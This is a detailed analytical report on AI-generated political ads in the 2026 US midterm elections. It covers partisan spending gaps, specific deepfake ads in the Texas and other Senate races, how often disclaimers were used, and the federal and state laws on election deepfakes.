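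Democratic sponsors bought few AI-generated ads, but in September they were spending more per ad than Republicans. Their 18 or so ads averaged $620,000, for a total of about $11 million, while Republican ads averaged about $510,000. With so few Democratic ads, one or two expensive ones could account for the difference. By October the Republican average had risen to about $680,000. Republicans had added $54 million in those weeks, and Democrats had added at most about $5 million.

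The project classifies ads by sponsor. An ad in which one Republican attacks another in a primary counts as Republican, so the 90% figure does not measure how much AI-made material attacked Democrats.

### The largest sponsors

The project's September release does not rank the sponsors of AI-generated ads or divide them into candidates, party committees and outside groups. Neither do Greenwood's and Rogelberg's articles on the October count. Individual reports give sums for a few sponsors. Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure purchase for its Talarico parody on June 9, according to FiftyPlusOne, and Make Oklahoma Great Again spent a little over $200,000 on its ad. These two sums add up to at most about $1.2 million, less than 1% of the national total.

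The NRSC is a better guess for one of the top sponsors. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported that it had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats. Seven ads at the October average for Republican sponsors would have cost about $5 million to show, which is under 3% of the $187 million. But the committee may well have made more ads later, and a national committee can spend far more than the average to show an ad in a close race.

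A sponsor's large advertising budget is weak evidence that it spent heavily on AI-generated ads. Fortune (2026) reported that MAGA Inc., the political fund associated with Trump, spent $10 million on television and digital ads for Paxton in one week around the start of September. It is unknown how much of that money, if any, went to AI-generated ads.

Senate advertising as a whole gives some idea of which type of sponsor paid for the AI-generated ads. In the two weeks to October 11, outside groups supplied 82% of ad spending in Ohio, 77% in Texas and 72% in Michigan, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The Republican candidates in those three states spent about $1.4 million in total, less than 1% of the roughly $158 million spent on ads on their side. Their Democratic opponents spent nearly $30 million, a third of their side's total. Most of the money that did not come from outside groups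 or candidates alone was probably spent by parties, or by candidates and parties in coordination.

If AI-generated ads in Senate races had the same mix of sponsors as Senate ads overall, outside groups paid for most of them and Republican candidates for almost none. In governor's races, candidates paid for much of the $822 million in ads by mid-May, whereas groups supplied almost 62% of Senate spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming*. The split between candidates and groups for AI-generated ads therefore depends on how many of them ran in governor's races. Candidates such as Paxton also released AI-generated attacks under their own names, but a campaign can post a video on X without paying to promote it.

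### More money overall

Republicans outspent Democrats on Senate ads overall last fall, so they would have led in AI-generated ads even if both parties had used AI equally, but by much less. Between September 28 and October 11, advertisers spent $267 million for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million for Democratic ones, a 58% Republican share. If Republicans had paid for the same share of the AI-generated ads on the October list, they would have spent about $79 million on them instead of $121 million.

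For every dollar Democrats spent, Republicans spent $1.36 on Senate ads but at least $7.30 on AI-generated ads. This means Republicans put at least five times as large a share of their ad money into AI-generated ads as Democrats did. The exact multiple is unreliable because it compares two weeks of Senate advertising with a whole cycle of AI-generated ads in all kinds of races, but no plausible correction would make the two shares nearly equal. Even in Texas, among the most lopsided of the big Senate races in those weeks, Republicans' share of ad spending was 73%.

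The timing also counts against the idea that Republicans sponsored most of the AI-generated ads simply because they had more to spend. Their spending lead developed partly in late summer and fall. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found more money on the Republican side in nine of the top ten Senate races over the month to mid-September. In Texas, Talarico and his allies spent nearly $30 million on ads between the May runoff and early September, while pro-Paxton groups spent less than $3 million, according to Fortune. By early September, Republicans were already responsible for 80% of the AI-generated ads nationwide.

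The parties' different mix of sponsors explains a little more of the Republican lead. An outside group has less to lose than a candidate if voters dislike a fake video, because its name is not on the ballot. Republicans depended more on such groups, so they might have used more AI for that reason alone.

The Ohio, Texas and Michigan figures allow a rough test. Republicans accounted for 64% of all ad spending in the three races, or 73% excluding the candidates' own spending. So even if candidates never used AI, and all other sponsors on both sides used it at the same rate, Republicans would have paid for 73% of the AI-generated ads, well short of 88%. Democratic groups and party committees had about $59 million to spend in those three states in two weeks, enough to buy plenty of AI-generated ads.

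### The White House, the NRSC and Republican consultants

Republican campaigns had an example in the White House, whose digital team regularly posted AI-generated material praising Trump and attacking his critics. Axios described this as setting the tone for the party. At least one candidate, Mike Collins, who was running for Senate in Georgia, cited the White House when he defended releasing a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff: "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

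FiftyPlusOne suggests that Trump's fondness for AI gave Republican candidates "something of a permission structure", though it acknowledges that nobody can be sure. The idea fits the spending pattern well. A campaign worried about looking dishonest has less to fear within its own party if the president does the same thing every week. But Collins is only one candidate, and he had an obvious interest in pointing to someone more powerful when reporters asked about his ad.

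An NRSC spokesperson told Axios that the committee used AI to create ads, analyze data and find new small donors. Candidates and consultants who depend on the committee's support could see that it would not object to AI. It is hard to know how many of them followed its example, since they could also have taken the idea from the White House or from each other.

Republican strategists were adopting AI for much more than ads. Some used Aaru, whose software simulates an electorate with AI agents, so that a campaign can poll it or test an ad on it before paying to run the ad. Others used MiroFish to forecast how simulated people would react to events such as the end of the Iran war, and EyesOver, which one Republican strategist called "crazy accurate", to follow trends on social media. Campaigns that trust these tools will probably be less hesitant to put an AI-generated crowd scene in an ad.

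Surveys of the consultants show the same partisan difference, but a smaller one. In the American Association of Political Consultants' 2026 survey, 64% of Republican consultants said they used AI daily, against 49% of Democrats. In what appears to be the association's 2025 survey, 68% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if the sponsor disclosed it, compared with 56% of Democrats and 41% of nonpartisan consultants. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 20%, 11% and 6%. The 2025 date is inferred from the overall usage figure that FiftyPlusOne reports with these answers, which matches the one Greenwood gives for that year.

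These gaps are far too small to account for a fivefold difference in spending alone. About half of Democratic consultants used AI every day, and more than half had no ethical objection to a labeled AI-generated ad, yet Democratic sponsors bought very few. However, most consultants do not decide what a Senate campaign's biggest ads look like. A few committees and super PACs control much of the money, so a modest difference in attitudes can become a large difference in spending if the people running those groups follow party leaders.

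AI may also have been more useful for the kinds of attacks Republicans made. It let them show opponents next to polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Democrats who wanted to tie a Republican to Trump needed AI less, because most Republican candidates had sought his endorsement and many had appeared beside him on camera.

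Republicans most readily cited cost. They told Axios that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, and strategists quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) also called AI videos persuasive and well suited to satire. But the tools cost Democrats the same, and production is a small part of what a large sponsor pays. If saving money were the main motive, Democrats should have used AI more, because they were the side short of money in most of the big Senate races last fall.

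Republican strategists did not give up on AI after the party's heavy losses in November. They said campaigns were still learning how to use it in ads and had a lot left to try (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

### Why Democrats held back

Democratic strategist Larry Huynh told Axios that many Democrats use AI, but that he saw "a lot of skepticism" in the party, more than among Republicans. Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about losing their jobs to AI.

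A formal Democratic National Committee (DNC) policy barred staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A DNC official said that Gemini worked well with the committee's existing tools and that staff were using AI more under the policy than before. The rules look like an ordinary company's software policy and apply only to the committee's own employees, so a super PAC or a Senate candidate's ad-maker could ignore them. They are better evidence of the party's caution than an explanation of why Democratic sponsors ran fewer AI-generated ads.

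Fear of a backlash probably mattered more. Some operatives warned that a fake video could annoy voters or make its sponsor look dishonest. In a poll by the consultants' association's foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to put invented words in an opponent's mouth. Republicans had access to the same kind of research, so the risk alone cannot explain why the parties behaved differently.

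Democrats had an extra reason to avoid AI because they were attacking Republicans for using it. In an ad responding to Paxton's, Talarico said he didn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another Talarico ad, about data centers, carried a label saying humans had made it. A Democrat quoted in Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) said the party was focused on winning "on our values, on affordability, on our issues" and on doing so honestly. Even a harmless AI-made background shot could embarrass a campaign that had taken this position.

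Some Democrats were less careful. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video in which Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey boxes with Trump. The video is easier to defend than an invented speech by an opponent because the scene is plainly a fantasy and flatters the sponsor's own candidate.

Ridout attributes the gap partly to differences between the parties' voters. He told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favorably to AI-generated ads because leaders such as Trump had vocally backed building AI infrastructure. A Siena University and New York Times poll from May 2026 gives this some support. Among registered voters, 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% called it mostly bad, compared with 14% and 42% of Democrats.

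Even Republicans leaned slightly against AI in the poll, so "neutrally" describes their views better than "favorably". They also don't follow Trump on everything related to AI. In a Gallup poll, 63% of Republicans opposed building a data center in their area, not far below the 75% of Democrats. Ridout's explanation works best for primaries, where campaigns speak mainly to their own side. In a general election, a Republican ad also has to persuade independents and wavering Democrats. Yet by October, when most of the money was going to general-election ads, the Republican share of spending was at its highest.

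### Quieter uses that the count misses

Some of the gap could exist because the project has difficulty spotting less obvious uses of AI. If Republicans used AI for fake speeches while Democrats used it for backgrounds such as a kitchen or a factory floor, the list would exaggerate the Republican share.

The change in the count over the summer suggests that this effect is small. Between May and September, the project widened its search from deepfakes to AI visuals of any kind. If Democrats had made many of the less noticeable uses of AI, their share of the list should have risen. Instead, it fell from 18% to 11%, while the Republican share rose from 70% to 80%. The test is imperfect because the May list had only 33 ads and the campaign was also moving from the primaries to the general election.

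Disclaimers may even have inflated the Democratic share of the count. Democratic consultants were less comfortable with undisclosed AI ads than Republican consultants were. If their clients therefore labeled AI ads more often, the project would have found a larger share of the Democratic ads than of the Republican ads.

The list cannot show how the parties divide spending on ads whose use of AI isn't visible on screen. For Republicans' share of October's AI spending to fall from 88% to the 58% they had in Senate advertising, the project must have missed about $70 million in AI-generated ads from Democrats and other sponsors, and none from Republicans. That is unlikely, since Republican consultants use AI more often. More realistically, if the list includes only half of the spending and the missing half split 58 to 42, like Senate advertising in general, the Republican share would be about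 73%.

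## The races and what the ads showed

No tracker has published spending on AI-generated ads by race, so it is not known which races drew the most. Deck named no races. The Wesleyan Media Project divided its September total by party but not by state or office. Greenwood wrote about the October count but gave no sum for any of the 34 states on the list. The best-known ads came from the Texas Senate race, but that is weak evidence of high spending there, since a sponsor may have paid very little to show a famous ad.

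### What is known about spending by race

Spending figures for AI-generated ads have been published for only three races. Two of them cover the Oklahoma ad and Citizens for Sanity's six-figure purchase in Texas. The third, from the Michigan Senate race, is less certain. A filing lists $80,000 in media spending against a candidate whom a group called The Front Line Action had attacked with an AI-generated ad, but it doesn't identify the ad, so the money may not have been for that one. Even with Michigan included, the known sums total at most 0.7% of the $187 million.

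Figures for all advertising are much better than those for AI-generated ads. In the two weeks to October 11, sponsors spent $100.2 million on the Ohio Senate race, $96.3 million on Texas, $49.6 million on Michigan and $41.8 million on Iowa, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Ohio had overtaken Texas as the most expensive Senate race, yet it rarely comes up in national coverage of AI-generated ads. Sponsors in Ohio may have used little AI, or used it mainly for background shots.

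Senate advertisers spent nearly $500 million nationwide between September 8 and 27, including more than $112 million in Texas, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026). The next two weeks bring the Texas total to more than $208 million. If AI-generated ads made up 2% to 3% of that, roughly their share of major races nationwide, sponsors spent $4 million to $6 million on them in Texas in just under five weeks. The true figure could be several times higher if sponsors favored AI in Texas, or much lower if the biggest buyers ran ordinary footage.

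Super PACs were the biggest buyers on the Republican side. Texas PAC bought about $51 million of ads in September, according to AdImpact figures in The Texas Tribune (2026). It is associated with the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that backs Republican Senate candidates. It is unknown whether any of Texas PAC's September ads used AI. If a tenth of the money went to ads with an AI-made shot, that would be $5.1 million, more than five times the maximum possible size of Citizens for Sanity's announced purchase. An ordinary AI-made shot in a super PAC's ad could therefore add more to the national total than a deepfake that made headlines.

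### The Texas primaries

The Wesleyan Media Project found that ads of all kinds in the two parties' Texas Senate primaries cost more than $164 million. In the Republican primary, Senator John Cornyn was defending his seat against Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, and Representative Wesley Hunt. Paxton beat Cornyn in a runoff on May 26.

In mid-January, Paxton shared an ad with an AI-generated scene of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Dallas who was also running for the seat. A narrator says that the two are opponents in public but "perfectly in step" in private. Paxton justified the ad by writing that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner", a figure of speech about working with the other party, and that she had called him her "best partner" in the Senate.

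A notice in small type at the end of the ad says that some of the AI-generated content "is satire that does not represent real events", according to Reuters. The Texas Tribune pointed out other signs of AI in the dancers' unnatural movements and the faceless people behind them. Crockett's campaign objected more to the ad's argument than to its use of AI. It told the television station KXAN that the ad attacked her for working with the other party on the opioid crisis and hunger, and that most voters would appreciate her doing so.

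Cornyn answered with a parody of the song "Love Shack" in which an AI-generated Paxton drives a convertible with women labeled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". The drive and the women are fabricated, but the ad refers to infidelity allegations that Paxton had faced throughout the campaign. Reuters did not mention an AI label in its description of the ad, and neither campaign responded to its questions.

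On January 21, Cornyn also attacked Hunt with a fake video of him as a "show dog". It was more polished than Paxton's dance and had no AI disclosure. The Texas Tribune reported that detection tools, including Google's Gemini chatbot, put the probability that it was AI-generated at 99%. The Tribune acknowledged that such tools make mistakes, but its reporters also noticed blurred signs and an oddly folded American flag.

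No placement costs have been published for these primary ads. Some were probably paid placements, because the Tribune's article drew on a review of five months of Facebook and YouTube ads. The candidates also posted the ads on their own accounts for free.

### The attacks on James Talarico

Talarico won the Democratic nomination in early March, and the NRSC released its deepfake of him on March 11. In the video, a synthetic Talarico reads posts that the real Talarico wrote on X years earlier and adds remarks that he never made. After the post about radicalized white men, a voice whispers "white men" and the synthetic Talarico says, "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appear in the lower right corner, in lettering that Reuters called easy to miss.

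Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, defended the ad by saying that Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words". The posts were his, but the NRSC scripted the asides, which made him sound pleased with himself. Viewers had no way to tell the two apart. Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, accused his opponents of "making deepfake videos to mislead Texans". No report gives a placement cost for this ad either.

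Citizens for Sanity's six videos about Talarico followed in June. The most famous is the 15-second song parody, which was the centerpiece of the six-figure purchase, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*. In a 2023 podcast interview, Talarico said he loved the trans children who had come to the state capitol the day before "to advocate for their humanity". The parody's lyrics go much further and have him celebrate "changing the gender of all your offspring". On June 8, the day before the group announced its purchase, Talarico said in an interview that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.

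The other videos mix fact and invention to varying degrees. In one, Talarico is a disheveled street preacher with a sign around his neck reading "God is nonbinary", and a woman hurries three children past him. In another, he rolls out a welcome mat at a border fence while men with tattoos and guns cheer. He had called for a "giant welcome mat" at the border, but the video leaves out that he also called for "a lock on the door" in the same remark. In a third, two women discuss a new language called "Talarico", a joke about his phrase "neighbors with a uterus".

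Tuquero found in Meta's ad library that the AI-generated ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so the same person can account for several. The library covers paid ads, so the group's spending on these ads belongs in a total like the $187 million. The song ad alone drew millions of views, so much of its audience must have seen it outside Facebook. Some of those views were probably unpaid views on X, where the group had posted the videos on its profile.

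The group probably also bought advertising time outside Facebook, or had not yet spent everything it announced. Even $100,000, the smallest six-figure purchase, would work out at about $71 per thousand impressions if spent entirely on Facebook, well above what advertisers usually pay there.

Citizens for Sanity did not respond to Tuquero's questions, and her article mentions no AI disclaimer on the videos. Ennis said that Paxton and "special interests in DC" were distorting Talarico's likeness because they could not rely on facts. On June 9, Texas Governor Greg Abbott also posted a picture on Facebook of what looked like a female Talarico. A check using Gemini found that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it. The post appears to have been unpaid, so it would not count toward the $187 million.

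Paxton's own deepfake of Talarico, released around the start of September, shows him at a desk, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. He starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that a label appears only at the 20-second mark: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence."

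Journalists disagreed about how much of the speech was real. Rogelberg called it a fabricated monologue, while Dale Leal wrote that it quoted things Talarico had said. Walker (2026) gave the most precise account in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reporting that the ad combined real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, took some of them out of context and changed some of the wording. So Talarico never gave this speech, but he had made remarks similar to several of those in the ad.

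Talarico said he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading", and that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton had needlessly risked provoking the public's hostility to AI. She told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations without AI.

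Paxton's campaign could not have spent much on showing the ad in its first weeks. Beyond the roughly $800,000 of ads it coordinated with the party in September, it bought only $670,000 of ads in the two weeks to October 11. Another $5 million or so of ad spending in those two weeks came from neither outside groups nor candidates acting alone. Even if all of that was coordinated with Paxton, his campaign would have bought or coordinated at most about $6.4 million of ads of all kinds. Dale Leal presented the ad as part of the Wesleyan count, so some of that money may be in the $187 million. Talarico could easily afford to reply, since he spent $16.6 million on ads in the same two weeks.

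### Georgia, Maine, Michigan and Kentucky

In Georgia, Mike Collins fabricated more of an opponent's words than the NRSC had with Talarico. In his fake video of Senator Jon Ossoff, which Axios dates to November 2025, Ossoff appears to say that he has just voted to keep the government shut down, and that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." The government did shut down that fall, but Ossoff never made this speech.

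Collins's spokesperson said the campaign wanted tactics that "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage". The video attracted coverage, which would have brought it viewers at no cost. No figure has been published for what Collins paid to promote it. Ossoff's campaign declined to discuss the video with Reuters. Days after the video ran, the campaign told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes to invent opponents' words or actions.

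The NRSC was more open about its methods in Maine. In April, it released a video with an AI-generated scene of the Democratic Senate candidate Graham Platner, shirtless and hunched over a laptop, while a synthetic voice much like his reads out real comments he had posted on online forums. Caldwell reported that the video has an AI watermark and that a narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end. Platner has said he regrets the comments and has "transformed over time". His campaign did not immediately respond to Caldwell's questions about the video.

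Only the Michigan case has a possible cost figure. The Front Line Action attacked Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Democratic Senate candidate, in a video with AI-generated scenes of cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The video disclosed its use of AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). EconoTimes, a small outlet, did not link the slogans to anything El-Sayed had said.

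A federal filing from September 14 lists $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for production, both spent to oppose El-Sayed. The filing doesn't name an ad, so the money may have paid for a different ad or for several. If it paid for this video, production was 13% of the total and cost about six times as much as Accetturo's Kalshi commercial.

In Kentucky, an ad against Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican facing a primary challenge, accused him of being in a "throuple", or three-person romance. AI-generated images showed him holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and checking into a hotel. The narrator called this "worse than adultery" and a betrayal of Trump. The affair was a metaphor for Massie's politics, but the pictures were realistic enough to worry him. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he said the ad's makers hoped "the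 older generation won't realize it's an AI-generated lie."

Deepfake ads also targeted Massie's challenger, Ed Gallrein, according to a Louisville Public Media report cited by Tuquero. The Washington Examiner called their race the most expensive primary in history, but that is probably true only among House primaries, given the $164 million spent in Texas. The Examiner's reporting doesn't show how much of the money went to ads made with AI.

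### Ads by Democrats

In the best-documented Democratic examples, the AI-generated person is usually the sponsor's own candidate or Trump. In December 2025, Crockett posted a cartoonish video that shows her as a baby accusing a baby Trump of rigging elections in Texas. It came from Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel that turns public figures into children. YouTube labeled it as altered or synthetic content. It seems to have been an unpaid post, and it would be hard to mistake for a real recording.

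Crockett's February 8 ad, "Texans don't back down. We rise.", was a less clear case of AI use. It presents her as a champion of Texans' rights and ends with her in the middle of a large crowd. Gemini identified the final image as made with Google's AI, and the Tribune noticed blurred faces and bodies away from the center. After critics accused Crockett of inventing supporters, her campaign said the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" by creative workers and union labor, but did not say whether any of them had used AI.

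An AI-generated crowd can mislead viewers about a candidate's popularity without faking anyone's speech. The Wesleyan count could easily miss this kind of image.

Josh Gottheimer's boxing video is more obviously artificial. It shows an AI-generated picture of him standing next to Bill Clinton and Barack Obama while a narrator makes the factual claim that he worked for both. In April 2026, Caldwell described the video as new and Gottheimer as a candidate for governor. Gottheimer ran for governor in 2025 and lost the primary that June, so the video probably dates from that campaign. It would then fall within the 2026 cycle but not be a midterm ad.

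California Governor Gavin Newsom was the most prominent Democrat using AI-generated video, according to Reuters. He often posted deepfakes mocking Trump, but not as part of a midterm campaign of his own. The $187 million would not include these posts unless someone paid to promote them.

### Five kinds of ad

The Wesleyan project has not published a breakdown of its list by type. Most of the ads reporters have described fall into five groups, although many belong in more than one.

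The most contentious ads are realistic deepfakes of opponents, such as the NRSC's of Talarico and Collins's of Ossoff. Some sponsors mixed fake clips with real footage, which made the fakes harder to pick out. In February, the Republican committee in Loudoun County, Virginia, inserted AI-generated clips of Governor Abigail Spanberger into footage of her response to Trump's State of the Union address. In one, she appears to say that she is working to bring in "commie socialist Marxism". The wording makes the joke obvious, but a subtler script in the same format could fool many people.

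Other ads show an opponent with unpopular figures, as the Massie ad did. Campaigns have long put photographs of two politicians side by side, but AI lets an ad-maker show them dancing or holding hands. Kat Wall, a Republican running for the Texas House, used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to portray her opponent, Representative Angelia Orr, as an ally of foreign adversaries. A narrator says at the end that the ad is a parody made with AI. Wall's spokesperson told the Tribune that the campaign used AI only for points it could document, and that it cited its sources so viewers could check them. The alliance shown in the ad is still fictional, even though documents could support a claim about Orr's voting record.

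Open cartoons and parodies are the easiest to recognize. Cornyn turned Talarico into a vampire called "Taxula" and Beto O'Rourke, a former congressman, into a monster called "Franken-Beto". The NRSC made a video game-style ad about Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates. The group Virginians for Fair Maps showed Spanberger burning down a barn to represent what it said her redistricting plan would do to democracy. The scene is a deepfake because it uses her likeness, but its message depends on viewers understanding that it is symbolic.

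Even an obvious joke can mislead someone who is barely paying attention. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that "lots of people mistake parody for actual content" because they are scrolling quickly. She said the makers of fake ads are often happy when people take the ads literally. Sponsors can also defend an ad by calling it satire, as Republicans did in New York after Democrats complained that an ad against Governor Kathy Hochul lacked a label.

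Sponsors can also use AI to flatter their own side. The Donut's *AI deepfakes gain popularity ahead of the midterms* (2026) describes an ad that shows Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, as a superhero rescuing civilians. Gottheimer's boxing match is another example.

The last group is generic background footage, such as a handshake or a factory floor, which rarely makes the news. The Washington Examiner's statement that sponsors used AI "almost exclusively" in attack ads is probably true only of the uses people notice. Because the Wesleyan total includes the full amount spent on each ad, ads that used AI only for background footage could account for a large part of the $187 million.

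The table shows where the main examples fit and whether they count toward the $187 million. "No sum reported" means the sponsor released the video as an ad but no report gives a placement cost. The sponsor may have promoted it heavily or just posted it.

| Example | Main kind | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Sanity: Talarico singing | Parody using a deepfake | Paid, six figures |
| The Front Line Action: El-Sayed and the cards | Invented attack scene, outside the five groups | Probably paid, perhaps $80,000 |
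| Paxton: Talarico rewriting Genesis | Realistic deepfake | Probably paid, sum unknown |
| NRSC: Talarico and Platner reading old posts | Realistic deepfakes | No sum reported |
| Collins: Ossoff on farmers | Realistic deepfake | No sum reported |
| Massie "throuple" ad | Opponent beside unpopular figures | No sum reported |
| Paxton: Cornyn and Crockett dancing | Opponent beside an unpopular figure | No sum reported |
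| Cornyn: Paxton in a convertible | Parody | No sum reported |
| Crockett: the crowd | Background that flatters the candidate | No sum reported |
| Gottheimer: boxing Trump | Flattering image | No sum reported |
| Crockett: baby Trump | Cartoon | Apparently a free post |
| Abbott: female Talarico | Altered image mocking an opponent | Apparently a free post |
| Spencer Pratt videos by fans | Cartoon and flattering image | Free posts |

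Pratt's AI-generated videos show how far free material can spread. In one, made during his run for mayor of Los Angeles, he appears as Batman fighting the incumbent, Karen Bass, who is the Joker. FiftyPlusOne reports that fans made many of the videos and Pratt shared them on his own pages, and it credits them with part of his rise to prominence.

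## Disclosure and the law

Most AI-generated ads had no AI disclaimer. In September, 69% of the ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list lacked one, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. Rogelberg reported that the share of ads without a disclaimer had passed 70% by mid-October. The project has not published a figure that runs through Election Day. If the September share of spending held, about $146 million of the $187 million went to ads with no disclaimer.

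### What the disclaimer rate measures

The September percentages work out to about 113 ads without a disclaimer and 51 with one. Sponsors had spent an average of about $550,000 per unlabeled ad and $345,000 per labeled one. Large sponsors may have used AI mostly for background shots, which many would not think to label, but the project has not published enough detail to check this.

The true share of unlabeled ads is probably higher than 70%. Researchers can search for disclaimers, so they probably find nearly all the labeled ads and miss many of the others. If by October they had found all of the roughly 60 labeled ads but only half of the unlabeled ones, there would be about 320 unlabeled ads instead of 160, and their share would be 84% instead of 73%.

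About half the ads on the list were unlabeled in May, before the coders had done much searching of their own. Their later searching may explain the rise to 69%, so the increase is poor evidence that sponsors became less open during the year.

A disclaimer also does little good if viewers don't notice it. The Republican Senate committee's deepfake of James Talarico runs for 85 seconds and shows a label for nearly all of that time. But CNN's Daniel Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found that the label is readable for only about three seconds near the start and five at the end. For more than a minute in between, while the fake Talarico talks, the label is smaller and fainter. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed the label the first time he watched the video.

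A sponsor can leave out a disclaimer without breaking the law. The Wesleyan list includes ads with an AI-made handshake or factory floor, while most state laws cover only realistic fakes of people or events. Many ads also ran in states with no such law.

### What federal agencies considered

As of September 2026, federal law did not require an AI disclaimer in political ads, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Two agencies considered the problem before the 2024 election, but neither adopted a labeling rule.

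The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to apply an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. The ban prohibits candidates and their staff from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule, but it issued guidance that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

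This guidance probably reaches few of the 2026 ads. An ad whose "paid for by" notice names its real sponsor is not clearly presented as coming from the person it attacks. The ban on misrepresenting an opponent also doesn't cover outside groups that act independently of a candidate. In spring 2025 the FEC lost its quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to make rules, so it could not have revisited the question until new members arrived.

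In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed requiring television and radio stations to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content, and to announce it on air if they did. Stations could still have shown the ads. The proposal would have covered cable and satellite channels too, but not streaming or social media.

Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, argued that the FCC was intruding on the FEC's jurisdiction. Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner who had voted against the proposal, became the FCC's chairman in January 2025.

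Congress has not filled the gap either. One bill listed by the National Conference of State Legislatures would have made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to distribute paid political messages with deceptive AI-generated audio. It died when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. After the Talarico deepfake came out, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, called for national protections. Opponents argue that federal rules would restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects.

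### Which ads a station can refuse

A strict federal rule protects candidates who buy broadcast ads. Under the Communications Act, a broadcaster may not censor an ad in which a candidate's campaign uses the candidate's own voice or picture. Commercial stations must also give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime, so they can't refuse all such ads.

In exchange, stations are safe from defamation suits over these ads. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that it would be unfair to hold a station liable for words it had no power to remove. A candidate who thinks an opponent's ad is defamatory can still sue the opponent.

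Party committees and outside groups have no right to airtime. A station may refuse their ads or ask for changes, and it can face a lawsuit if it knowingly runs a defamatory one. Lawyers for a person attacked in an outside group's ad therefore often write to stations to demand that they drop it.

A Texas station selling time to Ken Paxton's campaign would have had to run his deepfake of Talarico as delivered, provided that Paxton appeared or spoke in it. It could have refused the song parody by Citizens for Sanity, an outside group. Since outside groups probably paid for most of the AI-generated ads in Senate races, broadcasters could have refused many of them. Streaming services and social networks have even more freedom, because the access and no-censorship rules for broadcasters don't apply to them.

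### State laws

States have done much more than Congress. By June 2026, 31 had passed laws on deepfakes in elections, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight required labels, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even with a label. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported 29 states in August, probably because courts had struck down laws in California and Hawaii. Other counts differ by a state or two.

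As of mid-June, Public Citizen's *Tracker* showed no election-deepfake law in Iowa, Georgia, North Carolina or Ohio, which were among the states with the heaviest advertising. All four had major Senate races, and Ohio's was the most expensive in the country by early October.

Even where a law exists, it may apply for only part of the campaign. The most common window is the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Colorado's window opens 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election, and Texas's opens 30 days before an election. Maryland's ban applies all year. For the November election, a 90-day window opened on August 5 and a 30-day window on October 4.

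The Wesleyan count had already reached $137 million by October 11. Allowing for a week of spending inside the window, about two-thirds of the $187 million paid for ads shown before the window opened on October 4. A Texas-style law in every state would not have covered most of that spending, although it would have applied to some ads shown shortly before the primaries.

Another limit is that much of the legislation applies only if the sponsor meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters, as FiftyPlusOne noted. Such intent is difficult to prove. Spencer Pratt did not label his comic-book videos in Los Angeles, but he could argue that California law did not require him to because he did not intend to do either. Some other states also penalize people who should have known that what they distributed was fake.

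Maryland's deepfake law is strict but narrow. Labeling a deepfake is not a defense, and the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. But a prosecutor must prove that the person knowingly or recklessly used a realistic fake to produce materially false information, with a purpose such as influencing someone's vote. The prosecutor must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define that harm, and misleading voters about a candidate may not be enough.

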